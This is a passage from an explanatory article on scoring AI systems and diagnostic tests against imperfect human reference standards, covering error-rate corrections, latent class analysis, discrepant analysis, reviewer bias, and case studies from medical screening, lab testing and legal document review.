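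Most of the change came from leaving out the 23 uncertain images rather than from correcting wrong labels. On the remaining 27, the benefit was not significant even by the original labels (p = 0.087). Baltay and colleagues also compared the students' answers just before and just after they saw the classifier's. By the original labels, the students gained 7.7 points on the uncertain images and only 2.5 points on the other 27. So the AI mainly moved students towards the repository's answer on images where the panel saw no clear answer. When the researchers put the uncertain images back, the gain was not significant whether they counted them all as healthy or all as diseased.

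The study also doesn't show that the classifier had learned the repository's mistakes. The classifier matched the original label on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the other 22. The researchers had also fixed the classifier's mix of errors in advance, so its results on these images could not show what mistakes it would normally make.

The AI may still have helped, despite the panel's result. With only 27 images, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a second statistical test found one (p = 0.037). The 95% interval for the AI's effect by the panel's key also includes the effect measured with the original labels. The students' higher scores in the second row are not evidence of skill, since anyone who called all 27 knees diseased would have scored 77.8%.

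The panel is also a doubtful standard. Before their discussion, its members had a kappa of only 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on whether the disease was present. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, which may mean only that they were stricter. Baltay and colleagues call their answer key "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement". Their evidence shows that the measured benefit of AI depended on which experts wrote the key, but it doesn't show which experts were right.

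The choice of answer key also changed a secondary finding about personality. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the original labels, and slightly but not significantly more accurate when scored against the panel's.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often the human answers are wrong, and the errors are independent, the score formula can be solved for the model's true accuracy:

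a = (score + h − 1) ÷ (2h − 1)

In the running example this gives (0.78 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 90%, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on h. An evaluator who thought the person was right 80% of the time would get 97%, and one who thought it was 90% would get 85%.

Whether the person's and the model's errors are independent matters even more. With the overlapping errors, the formula gives (0.91 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.70, or 109%, which an evaluator can see is impossible. But if the model shared 45 errors with the person instead of 80, it would score 84% and the formula would give 99%, which is wrong but plausible.

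*TripScore* (2025), a study of language models for travel planning, applies a version of this correction to questions with three possible answers. Two wrong answers then match only half the time, so the second term of the score formula is divided by two. Pairs of human annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 83.9% of the time if their errors were independent. The model agreed with them 60.3% of the time, which the correction raises to 68.9%. The researchers checked their estimate against how often all three annotators agreed, and it matched. That check could not reveal a bias shared by all the annotators, because such a bias makes them agree on the wrong answer.

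Doctors usually need separate corrections for sensitivity and specificity. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares two methods, by Staquet and by Brenner, on a study of cell samples from 261 patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy with an estimated sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The biopsy was positive for 62 patients, and so was the cell test, but only 40 patients were positive on both. The uncorrected sensitivity is therefore 40 ÷ 62, or 65%. Staquet's formula is:

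corrected sensitivity = (biopsy specificity × cell-test positives − positives on the cell test only) ÷ (biopsy positives − (1 − biopsy specificity) × all patients)

Staquet's method gives (0.91 × 62 − 22) ÷ (62 − 0.09 × 261) = 34.4 ÷ 38.5, or 89%. Brenner's method gives 50% for the same patients. In simulations with independent errors, Staquet's method came close to the true values, while Brenner's did worse than no correction.

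Even Staquet's method can fail when a disease is very rare or very common. For two devices that detect tooth decay, it gave impossible sensitivities of 104% and 109%. When the two tests' errors were linked, both methods performed poorly.

An evaluator who can't assume that the model and the person make errors independently can still calculate a range for the model's accuracy. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower bounds for this situation. For yes/no questions, the model's error rate can't differ from the person's by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. In the overlapping example, the person is wrong in 15% of cases and the two disagree in 9%, so the model's error rate must be between 6% and 24%, and its accuracy between 76% and 94%. That range contains the true 90%, but it is too wide to show whether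 the model is more accurate than the person.

### Latent class analysis

Often nobody knows how accurate the human raters are. Latent class analysis treats the true answer as a hidden ("latent") variable and estimates every rater's accuracy at once from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect raters. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes the version that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, in which each rater has their own error rates and, for a given true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

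A simplified case shows how this can work without an answer key. Suppose each rater errs equally often on "yes" and "no" cases. If A is the agreement rate of two raters with accuracies a and h, the score formula can be rewritten as

2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2h − 1)

One pair of raters gives one equation with two unknowns, but three raters give three equations with three unknowns. Add a second person, who is right 80% of the time, to the original running example. The model agrees with the first person on 78% of cases and with the second on 74%, and the two people agree on 71%. For the model,

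(2a − 1)² = (0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and a is 90%, the correct answer. The same method gives 85% and 80% for the two people.

Now suppose the model and the first person share 80 errors, so that they agree on 91% of cases, while the second person's errors remain independent of theirs. The method now estimates that the model is 98% accurate, the first person 92% and the second person 75%. It overrates the two raters that share errors and underrates the independent one because it treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

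In the spam data, Cormack and Kołcz had two labels from web users and a careful one from the organisers of TREC for each of 80,476 emails. The web users' labels agreed with each other on 89.9% of emails, and each set agreed with TREC's on about 93%. From these figures, the simplified method gives TREC's labels an error rate of 1.7%, or nearly 1,400 emails. Cormack and Kołcz thought the true rate was probably not much worse than 0.5%, or about 400 emails. The estimates probably differ because the web users were misled by the same emails. Both of their labels contradicted TREC's on 1,467 emails, about four times as many as independent errors would produce.

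The full method allows different error rates for "yes" and "no" cases. With three raters, it has seven unknowns: how common "yes" is, and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns provide only seven independent numbers, so none are left to test whether the raters' errors are independent.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why tests' errors are often not independent. Tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or all of them may miss mild cases. Statisticians have developed models that account for these links, but Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe the usual ones as difficult to implement. A more serious problem is that the data may not show which model to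 use. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a complete gold standard, and reported that models with different assumptions about the links can all fit the data well but give different estimates of accuracy.

Using several language models as the raters makes the problem worse. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that the models share training data, benchmarks and training methods, so any amount of overlap is possible and the data can give only a range. Asking one model repeatedly adds little. In *Beyond Correlation* (2024), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and found that a model was highly consistent with itself even on questions that divided people. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates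 that ten ratings from one model contained only as much information as one or two independent ratings. An ordinary latent class analysis of such ratings underestimated the error rates.

Latent class analysis can still be better than treating one imperfect rater as a gold standard. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that ignoring linked errors biased the results, but concluded that assuming independent errors was still much better than assuming that an imperfect test was perfect. The overlapping example is an exception, since the raw score of 91% is closer to the true 90% than the estimate of 98% is. An evaluator could find out which situation applies by having experts carefully check a random sample of both disputed and agreed cases.

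## Why correcting only the disputed cases inflates scores

In what laboratories call discrepant analysis, a reviewer checks only the disputed cases, corrects the human answers that turn out to be wrong, and scores the model again with the corrected key. This takes less work than checking the agreed cases too, and it keeps the model from being marked down for human mistakes that it avoided. But when the person and the model make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case and the model's wrong answer still counts as right, so the new score is too high even if the reviewer is never wrong.

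### A shortcut from infection testing

Discrepant analysis spread in the 1990s with DNA-amplification tests, which copy a microbe's genetic material to detectable levels. The older test for chlamydia was culture, which means growing the bacteria from a patient's sample. Culture misses some infections, so a new test that found them would appear to give false positives when judged against culture. Retesting the samples on which the two methods disagreed seemed to solve this.

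Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high, even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. Defenders of the method replied that its estimates of specificity were hardly biased, and usually less biased than estimates based on culture alone. In a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu used a published example to argue that the overestimates could be large enough to matter to doctors. Hadgu also objected there, on principle, that a new test should have no part in deciding who has the disease. Discrepant analysis gives it a part, because the new test's results determine which samples the laboratory checks again.

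The FDA discussed the problem with four of its advisory panels in 1998. In its 2007 guidance, the agency calls this method of correction "just a more complicated wrong solution" and tells manufacturers not to calculate accuracy or agreement from the corrected results.

### What a perfect reviewer misses

In the running example, a perfect review gives the model credit for the 780 agreed cases and the 135 disputes it won, a corrected score of 91.5%. The extra 1.5 points over its true accuracy of 90% come from the 15 questions that both got wrong. In general, with a perfect reviewer and two possible answers,

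corrected score = true accuracy + shared error rate

In the version with overlapping errors, the two agree on 910 questions and the model is right in 70 of the 90 disputes. Its corrected score is 98%, although its true accuracy is still 90%.

The person's score is too high by the same amount. It is 86.5% in the first version and 93% in the second, when it should be 85%. Both versions therefore give the correct 5-point gap between person and model, but all four scores are too high.

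The next table applies the same correction to four models, reviewing each one's disputes with the same person separately.

| Model | True accuracy | Model's corrected score | Person's corrected score | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 85% | 15 points |
| Independent errors | 90% | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5 points |
| Overlapping errors | 90% | 98% | 93% | 5 points |
| Exact copy of the person | 85% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

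The copy scores as well as the perfect model because it never disagrees with the person, which leaves the reviewer nothing to check. To rank the models, an evaluator should compare their leads over the person instead of their corrected scores. The evaluator could also pool the disputes from all the models and correct a single answer key. Every model shares the errors left in that key, so they raise all the scores equally. But a later model that gets those questions right will lose marks.

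### Whether a corrected score is better than none

The defenders of discrepant analysis were right that a biased score can still be closer to the truth than the original one. With independent errors, the correction moves the model's score from 78% to 91.5%, much closer to the true 90%, but when the errors overlap, it moves the score further away, from 91% to 98%.

If the person makes H mistakes and the model repeats S of them, the original score is off by the difference between H and 2S, and the corrected score is off by S. The correction therefore makes the score more accurate only if the model repeats fewer than a third of the person's mistakes, as it does in the first version but not in the second. An evaluator who has reviewed only the disputes can't tell which version applies.

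The FDA's example of 220 people shows how much the correction can distort a sensitivity estimate. The new test and the older one disagree on nine people, and the new test is right about eight of them according to the reference standard. After the correction, the new test matches the key for 219 of the 220 people, and its sensitivity appears to be 45 ÷ 46, or 97.8%. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%, so the uncorrected figure of 90.9% was closer. The main reason is that six people had the condition but tested negative on both tests, and the corrected key counts all six as healthy.

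Settling the disagreements shows how much more often one test is right than the other among the people tested. The new test was right in eight of the disputed cases and the older test in one, so the new test was right for seven more people, or 3.2% of the 220. The FDA says that settling disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. That is too strong for overall accuracy, but it does apply to sensitivity, which depends on the total number of patients, including those both tests missed.

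The correction can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so a higher score afterwards is not evidence that the model is good. The FDA points out that even settling the disputes by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. If a model guessed at random on the 1,000 questions, it would agree with the person on about 500. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each of the other 500 would side with the model on about 250 of them, which would raise its score from about 50% to about 75%.

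### Auditing the agreed cases

An evaluator can fix the problem by also having the reviewer check a random sample of the agreed cases. In the running example, 15 of the 780 agreed answers are wrong, or about 2%. With overlapping errors, 80 of the 910 are wrong, or about 9%. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 agreed cases in each version and finds 2 and 9 errors. The model's accuracy is then

[agreed cases × (1 − share found wrong) + disputes the model won] ÷ all cases

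This gives (780 × 0.98 + 135) ÷ 1,000 = 89.9% in the first version and (910 × 0.91 + 70) ÷ 1,000 = 89.8% in the second. Both are very close to the true 90%, and the reviewer checked 320 cases in the first version and 190 in the second, instead of 1,000.

A sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty, though. If it contains two errors, the share of wrong answers among all the agreed cases could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, which puts the model's accuracy between 86% and 91%. If it contains nine, the accuracy range is 83% to 94%. Checking 400 agreed cases in the second version would narrow that range to about 87% to 92%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 5-point gap.

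Shared errors can easily be as common as in the second version, since the study of AI tutors found 10 in 100.

The evaluator also has to weight the sample correctly. In the FDA's example, both tests were negative for 171 people. Suppose the laboratory rechecks a random third of them, plus everyone who was positive on at least one test, and finds two patients whom both tests missed. Each represents three people, so both tests probably missed six patients, and the new test's sensitivity is 44 ÷ 51, or 86.3%. Without weighting, the laboratory would add only two patients to the total and get 44 ÷ 47, or 93.6%.

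Audits work worst when the condition is rare. Suppose a person and a model both clear 10,000 patients, of whom 10 are ill. A random check of 500 would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. If it found one, the evaluator would estimate that 20 were ill. Studies of rare diseases therefore need a very large audit or another source of information, such as the later cancer diagnoses used in the breast screening studies.

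An audit still breaks Hadgu's rule, because the new test helps determine which cases the reviewer sees, but this does no harm if every case has a known chance of selection and the evaluator weights the results accordingly. The quality of the reviewer matters more. The FDA accepts this design only if the disputes and the sample go to a proper reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues looked at versions that use another imperfect test to check the cases, and concluded that researchers still need to find out whether auditing agreed cases removes enough of the bias.

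### A simulated correction

The simulation by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research also tested the effect of correcting disputed labels. When a perfect reviewer settled every disagreement between the weaker model and the human answer key, the model's measured recall rose from 0.63, well below the true 0.77, to 0.79, slightly above it. For the stronger model, the corrected recall was 0.81, which matched the true figure.

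This was a single run with 100 texts, only 31 of them true positives, so each one a model finds adds about 3 points to its recall. The run illustrates the mechanism but can't show how large the inflation usually is. The simulation's settings imply that the corrected recall would be about 3 points too high on average for the weaker model and 2 points too high for the stronger one.

The institute also tried using a fallible human to settle the disagreements, which gave a recall of 0.80 for the weaker model. For the stronger model, the code mistakenly reused the perfect reviewer's corrections, so the 0.81 result is not evidence about human reviewers.

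### How laboratories use their retests

Researchers continued to publish corrected scores after Hadgu's criticism. Ling, Flores and colleagues (2008), in *Commercial Nucleic-Acid Amplification Tests for Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Respiratory Specimens*, combined 125 studies of tuberculosis tests. They preferred uncorrected results because they expected corrected ones to be too high, but had to use corrected results for 37 studies (30%).

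They compared the two groups using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number that is higher for more accurate tests. The ratio in the corrected studies was 0.95 times that in the others (95% interval 0.54 to 1.66), so there was no sign of inflation. This is surprising, because correcting the disputes can only raise the ratio within a given study. Researchers may have been more likely to correct their results when the original ones were poor. Scoring the same data with and without the corrections is a better test.

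Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, did this for a panel that tests spinal fluid for 16 microbes. They compared it mainly with a rival panel. The new panel detected 222 of the 260 infections that the comparison tests found, or 85.4%. After the researchers investigated the 62 discrepancies, the figure rose to 223 of 234, or 95.3%.

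Nearly all of this gain came from cases where the new panel had apparently missed an infection. The researchers reclassified 27 of these 38 cases as correct negatives, mostly because another DNA test also found nothing. They reclassified only one of the 24 apparent false alarms as a real infection.

Some of the reclassifications are doubtful. In 5 of the 27 cases, a separate test from the patient's normal care had also been positive, but the negative retest outweighed both positive results. One of those tests was for cryptococcal antigen, a sign of fungal infection, and Farnsworth and colleagues describe that test as more sensitive than PCR. If the five still counted as misses, the new panel's figure would be 93.3%.

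The retests also didn't cover results on which the new panel and the comparison tests agreed, including 25,712 negatives. If 12 of those negatives were infections that both had missed, the new panel's detection rate would be 223 out of 246, or about 91%. It is plausible that both missed the same infections, because both relied on PCR. However, Farnsworth and colleagues published the figures from before and after the correction and listed every discrepancy, so readers can check the decisions themselves.

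In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023) compared a DNA-based panel with culture on 1,544 samples of joint fluid and reported a sensitivity of 90.5%. They investigated the disagreements between the two methods but did not change the main results. Further tests supported the panel on 76 of its 79 apparent false alarms and culture on 14 of the panel's 20 apparent misses. By a rough calculation, correcting the results would have raised the panel's sensitivity to about 94%.

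Esteban and colleagues put these findings in a separate table instead. This lets readers see that culture probably missed dozens of infections, without implying that all 1,544 samples were fully checked. The evidence for the panel is still weaker than 76 out of 79 suggests, because most of the further tests were also PCR and could have detected the same harmless traces of DNA.

### The platinum standard in abstract screening

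Researchers who summarise medical studies face the same problem when they use language models to sort abstracts. In one project, two people independently decided whether each of 1,020 rheumatology trials had tested a drug, and a third person settled their disagreements. The researchers called the result the human gold standard, and also gave the task to eight small language models.

A fourth person, who could read the models' reasons, then reviewed the abstracts on which at least four models had contradicted the gold standard (more than four, according to the description of the method). The researchers called the corrected answers the "platinum standard" and used them to score both the people and the models.

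The reviewer reopened 88 abstracts and sided with the models on 38 of them. The models' reasons may have influenced some of those decisions, but the reviewer clearly didn't accept the reasons automatically. The larger problem is that nobody reopened the other 932 abstracts, and the gold standard's reported accuracy of 96.3% counts the human answer as correct on all of them. As with the appeals at TREC, only challenges from the systems under test could change the answer key.

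The threshold of four models can distort an individual model's score in either direction. If a model was right but too few others agreed with it, the platinum standard still counts its answer as wrong. If it made the same mistake as the people and most of the other models, its answer counts as correct.

The project's main comparison also favours the models. When at least four out of five models gave the same answer, that answer was typically right 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.3% for people. But the models reached this level of agreement on only about 87% of the abstracts, probably the easier ones, while the human figure covers all 1,020. A fair comparison would score the people on the same 87%.

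### Reporting a corrected score

The FDA recommends publishing the original comparison unchanged. If a laboratory has retested the disagreements, it should report the results separately and mark the agreed cases as unchecked. An evaluator of an AI system can do the same, and should also explain how the reviewed cases were selected and how undecided ones affected the score. For the running example, with an audit of 100 agreed cases, a report would contain these figures:

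| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement before the review | 780 of 1,000 cases |
| Disputes | 135 for the model, 85 for the person, none undecided |
| Audit of agreed cases | 100 chosen at random, 2 found wrong |
| Model's lead over the person | 5 percentage points |
| Model's estimated accuracy | 89.9% (86% to 91%, allowing for chance in the audit) |

An evaluator who hasn't audited any agreed cases can still report the agreement, the disputes and the model's lead. But the corrected score of 91.5% is then only an upper limit on the model's accuracy, assuming the reviewer made no mistakes.

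## How reliable the reviewer is

Reviewers make mistakes. The reviewer is usually another person, often with the same training as the one whose decision is in dispute, so most reasons to doubt the original decision are also reasons to doubt the reviewer's verdict. An evaluator could appoint someone to check the reviewer, but the same doubts would apply to that person. The evaluator can stop adding reviewers only by finding evidence that doesn't depend on another opinion, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis, or by deciding that the remaining errors are tolerable. To decide that, the evaluator needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong and whether the mistakes favour the human or the AI.

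### Even-handed and lopsided errors

In the running example, the model was right in 135 of the 220 disputes and the person in 85. Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time, whichever side was right. The reviewer then credits the model with 80% of the disputes it should win and, by mistake, with 20% of those it should lose:

0.80 × 135 + 0.20 × 85 = 108 + 17 = 125

The reviewer sides with the model in 125 of the disputed cases and with the person in 95. This reduces the model's lead from 50 cases to 30, or from 5 percentage points to 3. If a reviewer is right with probability r, whichever side is correct, the lead is multiplied by 2r − 1, which is 0.6 here. McNemar's statistic falls from 11.4 to 4.1, just above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

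Now suppose the reviewer is right 95% of the time when the person was right, but only 65% of the time when the model was right. The model's share is then

0.65 × 135 + 0.05 × 85 = 87.75 + 4.25 = 92

The person gets 128 and appears 3.6 points more accurate than the model. McNemar's statistic is 5.9, so the evaluator would report a significant result in the wrong direction.

| Reviewer | Right when the model was right | Right when the person was right | Disputes credited to the model | Disputes credited to the person |
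|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 135 | 85 |
| Even-handed | 80% | 80% | 125 | 95 |
| Favours the person | 65% | 95% | 92 | 128 |
| Favours the model | 95% | 65% | 158 | 62 |

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this danger. The reviewer who reverses the result is right in 77% of the disputes, almost as often as the even-handed reviewer. The reviewer who favours the model is right in 83%, more often than the even-handed one, but nearly doubles the model's lead.

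Measuring how often two reviewers agree when both judge every dispute doesn't expose the problem either. Two even-handed reviewers with independent errors would agree on about 150 of the 220 disputes, and so would two reviewers who both favour the person, as in the third row.

A reviewer can favour the human decision-maker over the AI without being prejudiced against machines. A reviewer who has the same training as the decision-maker and looks at the same evidence will tend to overlook the same things. They will then usually confirm the decision-maker's correct answers, but also many of the mistakes.

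### Arbitration in breast screening

We can score the reviewers themselves in the study by Warren and colleagues, because later diagnoses showed who had been right. They sampled 50,000 women and excluded about 4,400, nearly all because the AI tool could not process their images. Pairs from a group of 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, some first read by two people and others by one person and the tool. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones before seeing the original reader's notes and the tool's marks.

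The table shows the share of women whom at least one of the two original readers wanted to recall, and the share still recalled after arbitration.

| Women | Number | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected at this screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
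| Cancer detected at the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Arbitration reduced false alarms, as intended. When the tool replaced the second reader, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. But it also lowered sensitivity for interval cancers from 32.4% (44 of 136 women) to 8.8% (12 of 136).

Before arbitration, the person and the tool together flagged 473 of the 723 cancers, compared with 403 for two people. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arbitrators dismissed nearly all of the extra cancers that the tool had flagged. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with the tool was no worse than using two people, within a margin of 5 points, but did not lead to earlier detection.

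By a rough calculation, the arbitrators did no better than chance at separating women with cancer from healthy women when the original screening had missed the cancer. By itself, the tool had recalled about 105 of the women whose cancers were found after this screening, and the arbitrators overruled it on 80 of them, or 76%. They overruled it on 74% of the healthy women it had recalled. They did far better on the cancers that the original readers had found, where they wrongly overruled the tool only 13 times.

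This lopsided pattern is to be expected if arbitrators tend to miss the same cancers as the original readers. A cancer too faint for one radiologist to see is often too faint for two more. Also, 93% of the arbitrated cases involved no cancer, so a pair of arbitrators who saw nothing definite had good reason to decide against a recall.

Distrust of the tool may also have contributed. The arbitrators said they were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases where they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48% of all the cases it helped send to arbitration. The tool cannot compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey considered it unreliable when earlier images existed. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women whose cases the tool helped send to arbitration. The arbitrators may have discounted the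 tool because they saw no change since the last screening, which would usually be sensible.

Not all 93 cases can fairly be counted as bad judgement. In 36 of the 84 with a known location, the tool had not marked the cancer correctly. In another 24 it marked only the cancer, and in 20 it marked the cancer along with other areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the tool found one but missed another. If only correctly located cancers count, the tool's sensitivity for interval cancers falls from 27% to 16%. The 24 cases where the tool marked only the cancer are the best evidence that arbitrators rejected good advice, although some of those cancers may have been nearly invisible at the time.

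The arbitrators knew which marks came from the tool, but Warren and colleagues point out that arbitrators in a clinic would know this too. The study is therefore good evidence of how the tool would perform in such a clinic, but weaker evidence of whether the tool or the radiologist was right about a given image. Without the follow-up, an evaluator relying on the arbitrators' verdicts would have counted all 80 of the later cancers as false alarms by the tool.

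### An adjudicator who almost always agreed with colleagues

Many reviews have no follow-up to check the reviewer against. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The tool finds and measures lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. Its results differed from the report in some way on 546 scans. A chest radiologist with 21 years of experience reviewed these scans and agreed with the original report on all but two.

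That is 99.6% of the disputes. The tool may have been wrong nearly every time, or the adjudicator may have deferred to fellow specialists. The adjudicator had both the tool's output and the original report, so the review was not blinded and its result can't show which explanation is right.

The original reports were not independent of the tool either, because the 18 radiologists who wrote them could see its output as they wrote. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues note that this could have made the reports agree with the tool more often, and so hidden some of its errors. It also means that in many of the disputed cases, a specialist may already have rejected the tool's answer. In those cases, the adjudicator was judging whether a colleague had been right to do so.

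The rules for what counted as a disagreement also seem loose. At least 236 of the 546 disputes involved a nodule's size, but the paper gives no minimum difference for two measurements to count as discrepant. It defines "actionable" nodules, which could affect a patient's care, as generally 6 mm or larger, yet its illustrations of missed actionable nodules include a 4 mm and a 2 mm nodule.

The tool probably did perform badly, because 180 of the disputes were about whether there was an actionable nodule, and an experienced specialist is unlikely to be wrong about most of those. But two in 546 is poor evidence of how often the radiologists were wrong. A blinded review of even 50 of the disputed scans, with both sets of findings in the same format and random order, would have been a better test, because the adjudicator could not have chosen the radiologist's findings out of deference.

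### When the model argues its case

A reviewer who hears the model's reasons may err in the other direction. In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to find responsive documents among 45,004 from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. To count as responsive, a document had to show compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, or a violation or reckless disregard of them, rather than just mention opioid sales.

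One method used aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity, and took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time. The other used a team of 24 people and took 1,123 hours. The team's decisions trained a program to choose what they should read next. Cimplifi, which supplied the team, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

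One expert supplied the reference standard by coding a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's output. He called 73 of them responsive. Measured against the expert, the results were:

| | AI tool | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |

The expert then re-examined 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had flagged, this time with the AI's reasoning and citations. He changed ten to responsive. *Results Are In*, an account on Relativity's blog by Keeling, one of the study's authors, presents this as the AI helping the expert find what he had missed, and stresses that the expert usually kept his original decision.

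The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert also moved six more documents to "borderline". He objects that nobody can tell whether the AI corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. No second expert checked the changes. If all ten were corrections, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. If some were not, the AI led him to change correct answers.

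Cameron calls the episode automation bias, the tendency to examine a machine's output less carefully the more polished it looks. This goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that any of the ten changes was wrong, and the expert left 135 of the 151 documents unchanged. But the evidence that the changes were corrections is just as weak. The expert would also have made about ten changes in 151 documents if all his original decisions had been right and he had accepted a plausible but mistaken argument one time in fifteen.

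Like the archivist Roger Christman, the expert may have changed some answers simply because he was reading the documents again, a third possibility that neither writer considers.

Also, the second look could only help the AI. The AI's recall of 88% implies that it had rejected about nine or ten documents that the expert called responsive, but nobody showed him its reasons. He might have changed his mind about some of those too. Nobody rechecked the documents that he and the AI had both rejected, so any errors they shared remained. Even so, the ten changed documents are too few to explain the AI's 24-point lead in recall over the human team.

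### A check that trusted the reviewers

The quality check in the human team's method reported a recall of 100%, but the expert's sample put it at 64%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes the study's explanation. The check sampled only documents that the program had set aside unread, and found no responsive ones. It therefore missed the responsive documents that the team had read and wrongly rejected. The program had also learned from those rejections as if they were correct.

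In effect, the check treated the reviewers as a gold standard. ACEDS gives an invented example of how much this can matter. Suppose reviewers accept 250,000 documents, reject 750,000 and leave 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 2% of them, or 80,000, are responsive, which puts recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Then someone also samples the documents that people have read, and finds that 10% of the accepted ones should have been rejected and 40% of the rejected ones should have been accepted. Recall is now

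225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

The same article describes a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran and colleagues on real documents. In the cases the article lists, the narrower check overstated recall by 16 to 36 points. The article also warns that people who know they are checking rejected documents may expect to find nothing. A judge in US litigation over insulin prices required a sample from the whole collection after deciding that the defendant's narrower proposal could produce unreliable figures.

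### Does an AI label change the verdict?

The Redgrave expert saw detailed reasons, so it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of knowing that they came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the effect of the AI label alone in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI.

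| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues put the effect at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. They found no significant difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size in either direction.

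Whatever the label on the suggestion, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from an answer they could have read off the checklist. Reviewers who see any earlier decision before forming an opinion may be drawn towards it, which would be a larger problem than the AI label. The experiment can't measure this effect exactly because no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion.

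The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. But in their study, teachers rated AI graders as less able than human graders whether the marks were harsh or lenient, and they gave these ratings only after giving their own marks.

Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from misleading labels. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which 223 physicians treated fictional patients for a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

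In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so its true effectiveness was zero.

| | Given the drug: "high" patients | Given the drug: "low" patients | Rated effectiveness: "high" | Rated effectiveness: "low" | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
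| First experiment | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians had seen the recoveries but still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the patients the AI had labelled sensitive. In these experiments, showing people the outcomes one at a time was not enough to correct their mistakes. This matters for case review because evaluators often hope outcomes will correct a reviewer's mistakes.

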